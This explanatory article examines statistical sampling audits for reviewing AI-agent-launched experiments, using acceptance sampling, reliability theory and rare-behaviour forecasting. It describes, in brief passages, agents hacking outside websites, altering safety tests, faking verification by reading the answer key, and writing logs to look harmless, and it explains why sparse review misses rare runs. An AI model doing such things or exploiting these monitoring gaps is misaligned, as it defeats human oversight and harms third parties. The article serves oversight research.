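# Statistical sampling audits of high-volume automated experiments

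## Why check only a sample of AI-run experiments

In a statistical sampling audit, people examine a random sample of a large group and draw conclusions about the whole group. Manufacturers inspect deliveries of parts this way, and financial auditors use it to test a company's records without reading every entry. AI systems can now launch far more experiments than their developers' staff can read, and one response is for human reviewers to check a sample and let the rest pass unread. Sampling can measure quite precisely how often an ordinary fault occurs, but it is much worse at finding a few dangerous experiments among many thousands of harmless ones.

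### What an AI-launched experiment is

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that pursues goals autonomously, working in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or a program that executes code, and deciding for itself how to do the task. For example, a researcher might ask an agent whether a change in the training recipe makes a small language model better at arithmetic. The agent can write the training program, start it on the laboratory's computers, fix whatever breaks, test the resulting model and write up the answer. A run is one experiment launched by an agent, together with its code, actions, outputs and log.

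A reviewer reads the log of a run, which contains the instructions the agent received, its replies, its tool calls and their results, such as terminal output or error messages. The log usually also includes metadata such as timestamps, error codes and the amount of text processed. Some logs include the model's reasoning trace, the intermediate text it writes before answering. Logs can be very long. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, agents attempted 40 computer-security challenges ten times each, and each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. If an agent used that whole allowance on new text, the log would be nearly two million words long, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 125 hours to read it. A typical log is presumably much shorter, but even at one hour per log, reading thousands of them would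 take thousands of hours.

Most faults in runs are mundane, such as a bug in a script or a summary that overstates a result. A high-risk run is one that could cause, or has caused, serious harm and that a competent reviewer would have stopped. For example, an agent might break into an outside computer system to get data it lacks, or quietly alter a safety test so that a dangerous model passes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers' agents have already tried to hack government websites and other companies.

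Reviewers can check a run before launch or afterwards. Before launch, they see the plan, the code and the permissions the agent is requesting, and they can prevent harm by refusing. However, they cannot see what the agent will do if its first attempt fails, and the agent has to wait for their answer. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report by the AI developer Anthropic that sessions of its model Claude are already idle about 80% of the time, waiting for human input. After the run, reviewers have the whole log and can judge what the agent did. Any harm has already happened by then, but they can repair it, stop similar runs, and estimate what the unread runs are like.

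If reviewers check only a sample of runs before launch, they can stop only the high-risk runs in that sample, and all the others start unreviewed. Checking a sample afterwards prevents nothing directly, but reviewers can use it to draw inferences about the runs they didn't check.

### Why reading time runs out

The largest public demonstration of research by AI agents so far is a November 2026 study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the preprint platform alphaXiv. Maier (2026) recounts in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 936 agents in 35 human-run laboratories worked for twelve weeks and produced 936 studies with code and data. The human operators chose topics, budgets and hardware, and were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents sent each other about 9,500 messages. For 1.92 million of the numbers they reported, they also recorded which output file each one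 came from. Checking each of those numbers for ten seconds would take one person more than 5,000 hours, or over two and a half years of full-time work.

In a blinded comparison with 202 human preprints, the agents' papers scored higher on rigour and lower on novelty, though the judges were AI models and the overall advantage came from one of the 35 laboratories. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported the study as evidence that the agents do rigorous research but still need human guidance. High average rigour is only mildly reassuring to someone worried about serious harm, because a few runs could still be terrible.

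The numbers are bigger inside the large AI developers. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research collected what the companies have disclosed, some of it from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as suspicious, and people read about 50 of those. Since the monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, Pistillo and colleagues infer that humans review about 0.0001% of the agents' activity, or one transcript in a million. Anthropic did not publish that share, but the estimate would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude for reading everything to be realistic.

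The volume is also unlikely to fall. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers at the company running more experiments than before and often keeping several agent sessions open at once. Review capacity grows in proportion to the number of reviewers, while the number of runs depends mainly on computing power.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) provides some evidence of what happens when output grows without a plan for reviewing it. The paper followed a company that had ordered its programmers to double their output with AI. The share of code changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, and human approvals without any comment roughly doubled. These were code changes at one firm, so the percentages may not carry over to experiments. Still, the company ended up checking only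 some of its work because it routed changes around its reviewers. It did not draw a random sample, which would have let it estimate how many problems went undetected. A laboratory that cannot read everything will also check only part of its work, but it can choose how to select that part.

### Drawing the sample

In a hypothetical laboratory, agents launch 100,000 runs a week, and reviewers can read 500 of them if ten people each read ten logs a day. Ten of the runs are high-risk, but nobody knows this. The example is optimistic in one respect, because reading 500 of 100,000 runs is ten times the effort implied by Anthropic's reported figures for its flagged transcripts alone.

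The population is the set of all runs the reviewers want to draw a conclusion about, here the week's 100,000. Prevalence is the share of those runs that are high-risk, here 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%. The reviewers draw their sample from a list called the sampling frame. Ideally the frame matches the population exactly, but it may miss some runs, for example because an agent started them on a machine that does not report to the central database, or because someone cleaned the database for another purpose. In their security example, Dubois and colleagues dropped empty and incomplete runs before the analysis, which makes sense when the aim is to find out whether a test measured what it should. In a safety audit, the same filter would remove every run that crashed or that somebody stopped partway, and those may be among the runs most worth reading. Conclusions drawn from the sample apply to the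 frame, and extending them to runs outside it takes a separate argument.

In a random sample, a chance procedure selects the runs, and every run on the frame has a known, non-zero probability of being selected, called its inclusion probability. In the simplest version, a random number generator picks 500 runs from the list of 100,000, so each run has an inclusion probability of 0.5%.

An alternative is to let experienced people read whichever runs look interesting. This is good practice for many purposes, but the results cannot be projected onto the unread runs. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at runs that hit an error or a length limit, and at successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. A reviewer who follows such cues will probably find more problems per hour than one who reads at random. But if 50 of 500 runs picked for their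 error messages are faulty, it does not follow that 10% of all runs are faulty, because runs with error messages are not typical. This method also gives a run that does harm without errors or odd timing no chance of being selected.

A convenient sample can easily be mistaken for a representative one. In the 936-agent study, one of the laboratories had founded a journal with an AI agent as its editor. When a billing problem paused the panel of AI referees, the editor read the code of three submissions waiting in the queue and found that none of it matched the paper's claim. In one submission, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. Although all three papers had a mismatch, they aren't reliable evidence of how common the problem was, because the editor read the papers that happened to be waiting that day, and we don't know whether they resembled the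 journal's other submissions. Three papers drawn at random would still have been a very small sample, but the uncertainty would have come only from the sample's size, and statisticians can calculate that.

One audit budget can cover both approaches. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors question researchers, without AI assistance, about work that AI largely did for them. They would give the auditors wide discretion over what to examine, but choose some of the audits at random so that trends over time are meaningful.

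### Three questions for one sample

People use samples of runs to answer at least three different questions, and a sample that is more than large enough for one can be nearly useless for another.

A random sample of 500 runs gives a good estimate of how common bad runs are, provided the fault is reasonably frequent. If 2,000 of the 100,000 runs contain a serious coding error, the sample will include about 10 of them, and the reviewers can report a rate of 2%, give or take a little over one percentage point. The precision depends almost entirely on the number of runs they read. If the laboratory had launched a million runs with the same error rate, a sample of 500 would have given practically the same answer, which makes sampling attractive when the volume of experiments keeps growing.

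The acceptance question is whether to accept a particular batch. For instance, a laboratory may want to decide whether to use this week's results to train its next model. It needs a rule fixed in advance, such as accepting the batch if no more than 15 of the 500 sampled runs contain a serious error. Any such rule will sometimes reject a good batch and sometimes accept a bad one, so the laboratory has to choose how often it can tolerate each mistake. It can tolerate some because a batch with a few ordinary errors is still usable.

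The detection question is whether the batch contains even one high-risk run. It is the hardest of the three questions and usually the one that matters for serious harm. One high-risk run in the sample is enough to answer yes, but if the sample has none, there may still be one among the 99,500 runs that nobody read. In the running example, the sample contains 0.05 high-risk runs on average. If conditions stayed the same and the reviewers drew a fresh 500 runs every week, they would find a high-risk run about once every 20 weeks. The agents would launch 200 such runs in that time.

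Rarer targets are harder to detect. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of research contributions would fail their audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Those numbers are manageable and suit the purpose of noticing a general loss of understanding in an organisation. But the high-risk runs in the example are 500 times rarer than failures at the 5% rate. Bodkin and colleagues say that at lower failure rates auditors must rely on signs of risk to find problems early. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) also concludes that very low error rates are practically impossible to rule out without an extremely large sample.

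People may mistake an answer to the prevalence question for an answer to the detection question. Reviewers might read 500 runs, find nothing serious, and correctly report that serious problems are uncommon, but someone more senior hears that there were none. If 10 of 100,000 runs are high-risk, reviewers should expect their sample to contain none of them in most weeks.

### How much direct evidence there is

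Few studies have tested sampling audits on AI-launched experiments. Bodkin and colleagues write that they know of no published work on how human reviewers could keep up with the volume of AI research output, and their own scheme is a proposal. Dubois and colleagues observe that much of what practitioners know about analysing agents' logs is in blog posts and internal reports. Much of the case for sampling therefore rests on methods that manufacturers, accountants and statisticians developed for other purposes. The arithmetic of random sampling still applies, because it depends on how reviewers choose the runs and not on what the runs contain. Other assumptions need rechecking. An inspector can usually recognise a cracked bolt, but a reviewer with 45 minutes to read a long log may miss a problem, and the agent that produced the log may have written parts of it to look harmless.

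## What a random sample shows about rare runs

### The chance of finding at least one

The chance that a simple random sample includes at least one high-risk run depends on the size of the population (N), the number of runs reviewers read (n) and the number of high-risk runs in the population (D). It is easiest to calculate the chance of missing all the high-risk runs and subtract it from one. The calculations below assume that reviewers recognise every high-risk run they read. Real reviewers miss some, so the true chances of finding one are lower.

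In the running example, N is 100,000, n is 500 and D is 10, and 99,500 runs stay unread. The chance that a particular high-risk run is among the unread ones is 99,500/100,000. If it is, 99,499 unread places remain among the other 99,999, so the next high-risk run also goes unread with a chance of 99,499/99,999. Continuing through all ten and multiplying gives the exact chance of missing everything:

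chance of missing all D = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − D + 1)/(N − D + 1)

Statisticians call the distribution behind this formula hypergeometric. Here it gives 95.1%, so the detection probability is 4.9%.

The ten fractions are almost equal, because taking a handful of runs out of 100,000 hardly changes the proportions. Replacing each of them with 1 − n/N gives a much simpler formula:

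detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^D

For the example this is 1 − 0.995^10, which matches the exact answer to within a thousandth of a percentage point.

A laboratory can also start from the risk it will accept and work out how much to read. If b is the accepted chance of missing every high-risk run, setting (1 − n/N)^D equal to b and solving for n gives

n = N × (1 − b^(1/D))

If b is 5% and ten runs are high-risk, n is about 25,900. The reviewers in the example would need a year to read that many logs, all of which come from a single week.

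Nuclear inspectors use the same formula, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 1982) set out in a manual for checking that nobody has diverted nuclear material. In one example, a fuel plant holds 12,000 items averaging 20 kg of uranium, and the inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing if 1,500 kg is missing. Someone would have to empty 75 items to take that much, so the inspectors need to check only 470. The formula slightly overstates the sample needed, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact answer is at most three items smaller in every case relevant to nuclear safeguards.

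The nuclear sample can be small because inspectors can tolerate a single missing item and are looking for at least 75. A laboratory may not be able to tolerate even one high-risk run, since one could be enough to cause serious harm. If only one is present, D is 1 and the formula reduces to n = N × (1 − b), so a 95% chance of finding it requires reading 95% of the runs. Reviewers are certain to find at least one high-risk run only if they read more runs than there are harmless ones. With ten high-risk runs among 100,000, they would have to read 99,991.

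| High-risk runs among 100,000 | Chance that 500 reviews find at least one | Reviews needed for a 95% chance | Weeks of reading at 500 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 95,000 | 190 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 25,900 | 52 |
| 100 | 39% | 2,950 | 6 |
| 600 | 95% | 500 | 1 |

Reviewers are more likely to catch a fault that keeps coming back. With ten new high-risk runs every week, they wait an average of 1/0.049, or about 20 weeks, to find a high-risk run, but the wait varies a lot. They have an even chance of finding one by week 14, a 37% chance of having found none after 20 weeks, and a 7% chance of having found none after a year. It takes 60 weeks to reach a 95% chance of finding one, and by then the agents have launched 600 high-risk runs. That delay may be acceptable if each run does a little damage that somebody can repair, but sampling is useless if the first run is a disaster.

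### What a clean sample rules out

In most weeks the reviewers in the example find nothing, and they then need to know how bad the unread runs could still be. The upper bound answers this. It is the highest prevalence at which a clean sample would still have a 5% chance of occurring. If a share p of all runs is high-risk, the chance that n randomly chosen runs are all harmless is about (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

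upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives the same expression for small clinical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. For 500 clean reviews, the bound is 0.597%.

A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper bound at about 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the equation becomes np ≈ 3. With 500 clean reviews, the bound is about 0.6%, or 600 high-risk runs among 100,000. (The exact hypergeometric calculation gives 595.) The example has only ten high-risk runs, so the bound from a clean sample is sixty times the actual number.

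According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulatory guidance favours it for assigning frequencies to some side effects that companies never saw in their trials. The paper adds that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Bad runs could also look more common than they are if someone treated the bound of 600 as an estimate of their number.

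The 95% means that if there were 600 high-risk runs, about 95 in every 100 such samples would include at least one. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true number is below 600, which would also depend on what the reviewers had reason to believe before they looked. Suppose they thought it equally likely that the week contained ten high-risk runs or none. A sample with no high-risk runs is certain if the week had none and 95.1% likely if it had ten, so finding none in 500 logs should lower their probability of ten only from 50% to about 49%.

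A sample that does contain a high-risk run produces an overestimate. One in 500 is 0.2%, which scales up to 200 high-risk runs in the population, twenty times the true number. The estimates are right on average only because most weeks' estimates are zero. A laboratory should investigate such a run, but it shouldn't conclude from one week's estimate that its agents have become much more dangerous.

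When a study reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising medical evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. A manager who hears that reviewers found nothing serious in the logs needs the equivalent facts about their review.

### A low rate can still be a large number

The rule of three doesn't depend on the total number of runs, so 500 clean reviews give the same 0.6% upper bound at any volume. For a million runs, that bound is 6,000 high-risk runs. Serious harm depends on the number of high-risk runs, and a laboratory that runs ten times as many experiments while reporting the same percentage may have ten times as many of them.

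Plant-health inspectors have the same difficulty with shipments of different sizes. The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) standard *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016) points out that a 1% infestation means 10 infested units in a shipment of 1,000 and 100 in a shipment of 10,000. According to its tables, to have a 95% chance of detecting a 1% infestation, inspectors must examine 95 units out of 100, 155 out of 200 and 211 out of 400, but only about 300 in even the largest shipment. If a country wants to limit the number of infested units that enter, IPPC suggests setting the tolerance as a number per shipment and adjusting the sample to match.

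The upper bound that a sample puts on the number of high-risk runs depends on the share of runs that reviewers read. Dividing the sample-size formula by N gives n/N = 1 − b^(1/D), which does not depend on the total number of runs. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 600 high-risk runs, a laboratory must read about 0.5% of its runs, which is 500 out of 100,000 or 5,000 out of a million. If it reads a fixed number of runs, its upper bound rises in proportion to the total.

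Combining clean weeks lowers the bound on the rate. After 20 clean weeks the reviewers have read 10,000 logs, and if the underlying rate has stayed constant, the bound drops to 0.03%, or 30 high-risk runs a week. The bound on the total for the whole period is still 600, because the agents have launched 20 times as many runs and the reviewers have still read 0.5% of them. It takes 60 clean weeks to lower the weekly bound to ten runs, and 600 weeks, or more than eleven years, to lower it to one. By then the laboratory will have replaced its agents many times, so the early samples will come from systems that are no longer used.

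### Why testing cannot prove a very low failure rate

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered this requirement reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. They asked whether anyone could show that a program met this requirement.

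They started from the best possible test result, a program that has run for some time without failing. They assumed that failures occur at a constant unknown rate and that the observer knows nothing else about the program. The chance that it survives a further time t after running without failure for a time t0 is then

t0 / (t0 + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. For an even chance of a billion more, engineers would first have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

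The formula also works with runs in place of hours. After 500 clean reviews, the chance that the other 99,500 runs are all harmless is 500/100,000, or 0.5%. This figure isn't a realistic estimate, because it leaves out what every laboratory already knows about its agents before reading their logs. But it shows that confidence in the unread runs has to come mostly from that knowledge, since the sample adds very little.

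Littlewood and Strigini worked out how strong the other knowledge would have to be. In the simplest version of their model, prior belief counts as extra hours of failure-free operation, added to the hours of testing. An engineer who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million hours without failure must start with prior belief equivalent to 999,000 hours, so in effect the engineer has to be convinced before the test begins. Such strong prior belief is legitimate if there is good evidence for it, and the paper discusses possible sources of that evidence.

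The record of similar products is one source of evidence about a new one. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten leave a one in twelve chance of failure. The estimate also depends on the new product resembling the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. A laboratory would have the same trouble deciding how far the good record of last year's agent applies to its successor.

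Engineers can also reason from a system's structure. An agent with no network connection cannot attack an outside computer, and nobody needs to read logs to know this. Such evidence can be much stronger than a few hundred clean reviews, but only if the system matches its description. Structural calculations tend to leave out mistakes that designers did not anticipate. They can also overstate the value of backups. In experiments, independently written programs often failed on the same difficult inputs, so the chance that two programs both fail is higher than the product of their separate failure rates. Mathematical proofs have a related weakness, since they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

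Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. They calculated that testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

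Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from their progress in fixing bugs. In one experimental program, removing six bugs had cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. They fitted a trend line and assumed that it would continue perfectly. The program would then meet the aviation target once 23 bugs were fixed, but finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The remaining faults are harder to find because testing reveals the frequent ones early. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

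Systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. AI laboratories can launch rehearsals easily, but somebody must also decide whether each result is acceptable, which is often the slowest part of a test. For experiments by AI agents, judging the result means reading a long log.

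Suppose the laboratory in the example wanted to show with 95% confidence that it should expect fewer than one high-risk run in the coming year. Its agents launch 5.2 million runs a year, so by the rule of three it would need about 15.6 million clean reviews, three times its annual number of runs. At 500 reviews a week, this would take 600 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. A better statistical model of the same results would not remove the difficulty, because a failure-free test contains so little information.

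### Forecasting rare behaviour from common behaviour

Recording how close each case came to failing gives more information than recording only whether it failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict how a language model would behave across far more questions than they had tested.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that usually gets a harmless reply may occasionally get a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful reply the question's elicitation probability (p). They measure it for perhaps 1,000 test questions and convert each value into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. They then fit a straight line to these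 points and extend it past the worst question in 1,000 to predict the score of the worst in 100,000.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, justifies the method. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the plotted line straight. The method also requires that the test questions come from the same distribution as the later ones, and that the ten highest scores lie far enough into the tail to show its slope.

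The forecasts were tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used between 100 and 1,000 questions to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 questions were used to predict the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, which is the dangerous kind of error because it falsely reassures developers. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

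These results are impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but the errors can be very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the tests used a stand-in for harm, such as the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence. In a smaller test that sampled complete replies, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

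Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the questions change after release, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. Their longest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend to billions of questions, but checking this would be too expensive. Even with a tiny model, *PosteriorBench* (2026) generated 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts to obtain reliable examples of seven unwanted behaviours, such as profanity.

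Measuring a small elicitation probability by asking a model repeatedly takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number with a technique called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies much more often. They then sample replies from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

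The same experiments show how much ordinary testing can miss. The model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took its single most likely reply. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Wording also mattered. When the researchers rephrased a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, without trying to trick the model, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one version of a task may therefore be a poor guide to a slightly different version.

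Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen questions, and the forecasts matched the results well. The test was fairly easy, however. They randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, so almost every unseen question had other versions of it in the test set, and the unseen set was only a little more than twice as large as the test set. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on an AI judge to recognise harm. The researchers acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful replies that the judge would miss.

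*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, without needing the model's weights. A one in 10,000 event can be broken into four steps, each with a one in ten chance given the one before. The program finds the prompts that produce the most severe tenth of replies, searches for similar prompts that produce worse replies, and repeats, then multiplies the probabilities. It needed as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts are artificial strings of text, and Eshra and colleagues state that the results do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use. They studied excessively long and repetitive replies, where severity rises smoothly. There may be no intermediate stages when an agent behaves normally until it suddenly deletes a safety record.

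Applying any of these methods to AI-launched experiments would take considerable extra work. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues requires the probability that an agent would do something harmful if it tried the same task again, but a finished log records only one attempt. Repeating 500 tasks 100 times each would add 50,000 runs, half the laboratory's weekly volume, and software would have to judge nearly all of them. The repeats would also have to run where the agent could do no real damage, and it might behave differently there. Angell and colleagues tested single replies and left tasks with many steps for future work.

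## Accepting or rejecting batches of runs: methods from manufacturing

A laboratory deciding whether to use a week's runs faces much the same problem as a factory deciding whether to accept a delivery of parts. Factories use acceptance sampling, in which they inspect a sample and accept or reject the whole delivery by a rule fixed in advance.

### How a sampling plan works

*Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online textbook on quality control, describes the basic procedure. The buyer groups the parts into lots, which are batches that the buyer accepts or rejects as a whole. The supplier should have made everything in a lot under uniform conditions. An inspector draws a random sample of n items from the lot and classifies each as good or bad. If at most c of them are bad, the buyer accepts the lot, including any bad items that were not inspected. Otherwise, the buyer sends the lot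 back.

A laboratory has no outside supplier to return a bad lot to, so office work such as billing is a closer comparison. Billing staff who find too many errors in a sample may check every record from that period and redo the faulty ones. A laboratory could do the same with its runs, or freeze the results while somebody investigates. According to the textbook, suppliers improve their work because returned lots are expensive. The research teams that launch the agents might respond similarly, since a frozen lot would leave them without a week of results.

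Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed much of the method in the 1920s at Bell Telephone Laboratories, whose parent company needed to inspect huge numbers of telephone parts. The US military adopted sampling tables during the Second World War and later issued them as Military Standard 105. It withdrew the standard in 1995, but manufacturers still use its civilian successors, ISO 2859 and ANSI/ASQ Z1.4.

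### The operating characteristic curve

An operating characteristic curve shows how often a plan accepts bad lots and rejects good ones, by plotting the chance of accepting a lot against the share of bad items in it. For a large lot with a share p of bad items, that chance is

P(accept) = Σ (k = 0 to c) C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Each term is the chance that the sample contains exactly k bad items, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Ideally the curve would stay at 100% up to the worst quality the buyer can tolerate and then drop straight to zero, but only inspecting every item produces that shape.

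Buyers and suppliers usually fix two points on the curve. The acceptable quality level (AQL) is a share of bad items that the buyer considers satisfactory. The chance of rejecting a lot at that level is the producer's risk, conventionally 5%. The lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD) is a share of bad items so high that the buyer wants to reject nearly every lot that has it. The chance of accepting such a lot is the consumer's risk, conventionally 10%.

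These plans work well for common faults. If the laboratory accepts a lot when no more than 15 of 500 sampled runs have a serious coding error, it will accept 95% of lots with a 2% error rate but only 10% of lots with a 4.2% error rate. Reviewing 500 runs is therefore enough to distinguish weeks whose error rates differ by a factor of two.

Reviewers can save some of that reading by sampling in two steps. In one of the textbook's examples, an inspector examines 134 items from a lot of 1,000 and accepts the lot if at most three are bad. In the two-step version, the inspector starts with 88 items, accepts the lot if at most one is bad, rejects it if four or more are, and examines another 88 only if two or three are bad. Both plans give the buyer nearly the same protection, but if 1% of the lot is bad, the two-step plan requires only about 106 inspections on average. It saves the most inspections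 when a lot is clearly good or clearly bad.

For high-risk runs, the natural choice is c = 0, which means rejecting the lot if the sample contains even one. Statisticians call this a zero-acceptance plan. The formula then simplifies to (1 − p)^n, the chance that the sample contains none.

| High-risk runs among 100,000 | Prevalence | Chance of acceptance with 500 reviews | Chance of acceptance with 5,000 reviews |
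|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 99.5% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 95% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 61% | 0.6% |
| 600 | 0.6% | 5% | less than 0.1% |

The lot in the running example, with ten high-risk runs, therefore passes in about 95% of weeks. Its prevalence of 0.01% is almost exactly the AQL of this plan, because a supplier who wanted 95% of lots to pass would have to keep prevalence at about that level. The LTPD is 0.46%, or 460 high-risk runs a week. Even though a single bad run is enough to reject the whole week, a plan with 500 reviews reliably stops only lots with hundreds of bad runs.

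Zero-acceptance plans are also bad at telling good lots from bad ones. With c = 0, the LTPD is about 45 times the AQL, compared with about twice the AQL for the coding-error plan. A larger sample moves the whole curve towards lower prevalences without changing that ratio. A steeper curve requires both a larger sample and a higher acceptance number, and the increase in sample size can be large. In another of the textbook's examples, with lots of 500 items and an AQL of 5%, lowering the level that the buyer wants to reject from 15% to 8% raised the sample from 51 items to 226.

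Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, advises military testers to set two separate quality levels, one they want to pass and one they want to fail. Without a gap between the two levels, one side bears most of the risk of a wrong decision. In one example, a system may fail at most 10% of the time, and the testers accept it only if it fails no more than twice in 50 trials. A system that fails 5% of the time then has only a 54% chance of passing.

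For high-risk runs the gap almost disappears, since the laboratory wants to accept lots with none and reject lots with even one. If the reviewers judge correctly, every lot they reject contains a high-risk run, so the only mistakes are wrongful acceptances. Making these rare requires reading nearly every run.

A buyer can at least choose which point on the curve to start from. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Acceptance Sampling Plans* (1973) copied its plans from the military tables but changed how to choose among them. The military procedure started from the AQL, which mainly protects the supplier and emphasises average quality over the long term. The Commission told its engineers to start from the LTPD and the purchaser's risk, because it wanted assurance about each individual lot. A laboratory worried about serious harm has the same reason to start there, because a good average over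 the year would not make up for one disastrous week. But if the laboratory set the LTPD at ten high-risk runs per 100,000 and accepted a consumer's risk of 10%, its reviewers would have to read about 20,600 logs for every lot.

### Removing the bad items from rejected lots

Many factories inspect their own products and have nobody to return a rejected lot to, so they use rectifying inspection. Inspectors replace every bad item they find in the sample, and if the lot fails, they examine all the remaining items and replace the bad ones. A failed lot therefore ships with no known bad items, but a lot that passes may still contain bad items that were not in the sample.

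The average share of bad items after this process is the average outgoing quality (AOQ):

AOQ = P(accept) × p × (N − n)/N

The AOQ is low when incoming quality is good, because there are few bad items, and also when it is poor, because most lots fail and inspectors remove all their bad items. The highest AOQ falls between these extremes and is called the average outgoing quality limit. For lots of 2,000 items with a sample of 50 and c = 2, the textbook puts this limit at about 2.7%. The factory can promise an average no worse than this limit without knowing how many bad items its production line makes.

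The same calculation for the laboratory, with 500 reviews and c = 0, gives a limit of about 0.073%, or 73 high-risk runs per 100,000. This is far below the 600 that are still possible after a clean sample, but it is an average over many lots and holds only if reviewers read every run in each lot that fails. At 500 logs a week, reading the remaining 99,500 runs of one failed lot would take almost four years.

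In the running example, rectification would help little even with unlimited reviewers. A lot with ten high-risk runs fails about 4.9% of the time, so rectification would lower the average number of high-risk runs that get through from 10 to about 9.5, while raising the average number of logs read each week from 500 to nearly 5,400.

Rectification also assumes that a bad item has done no harm by the time the inspector finds it, like a faulty bolt that is still on the shelf and can be replaced. This is true of some high-risk runs. If an agent altered a safety test so that a dangerous model would pass, reviewers can discard the result, provided that nobody has yet released the model or built further experiments on it. To ensure this, the laboratory would have to hold back each lot's results until the reviewers had decided. But if an agent broke into another company's computers, the damage was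 done during the run, and removing the run from the lot doesn't undo it. For harm of this kind, the average outgoing quality is meaningless unless reviewers examine the runs before launch.

### Checking less after a good record

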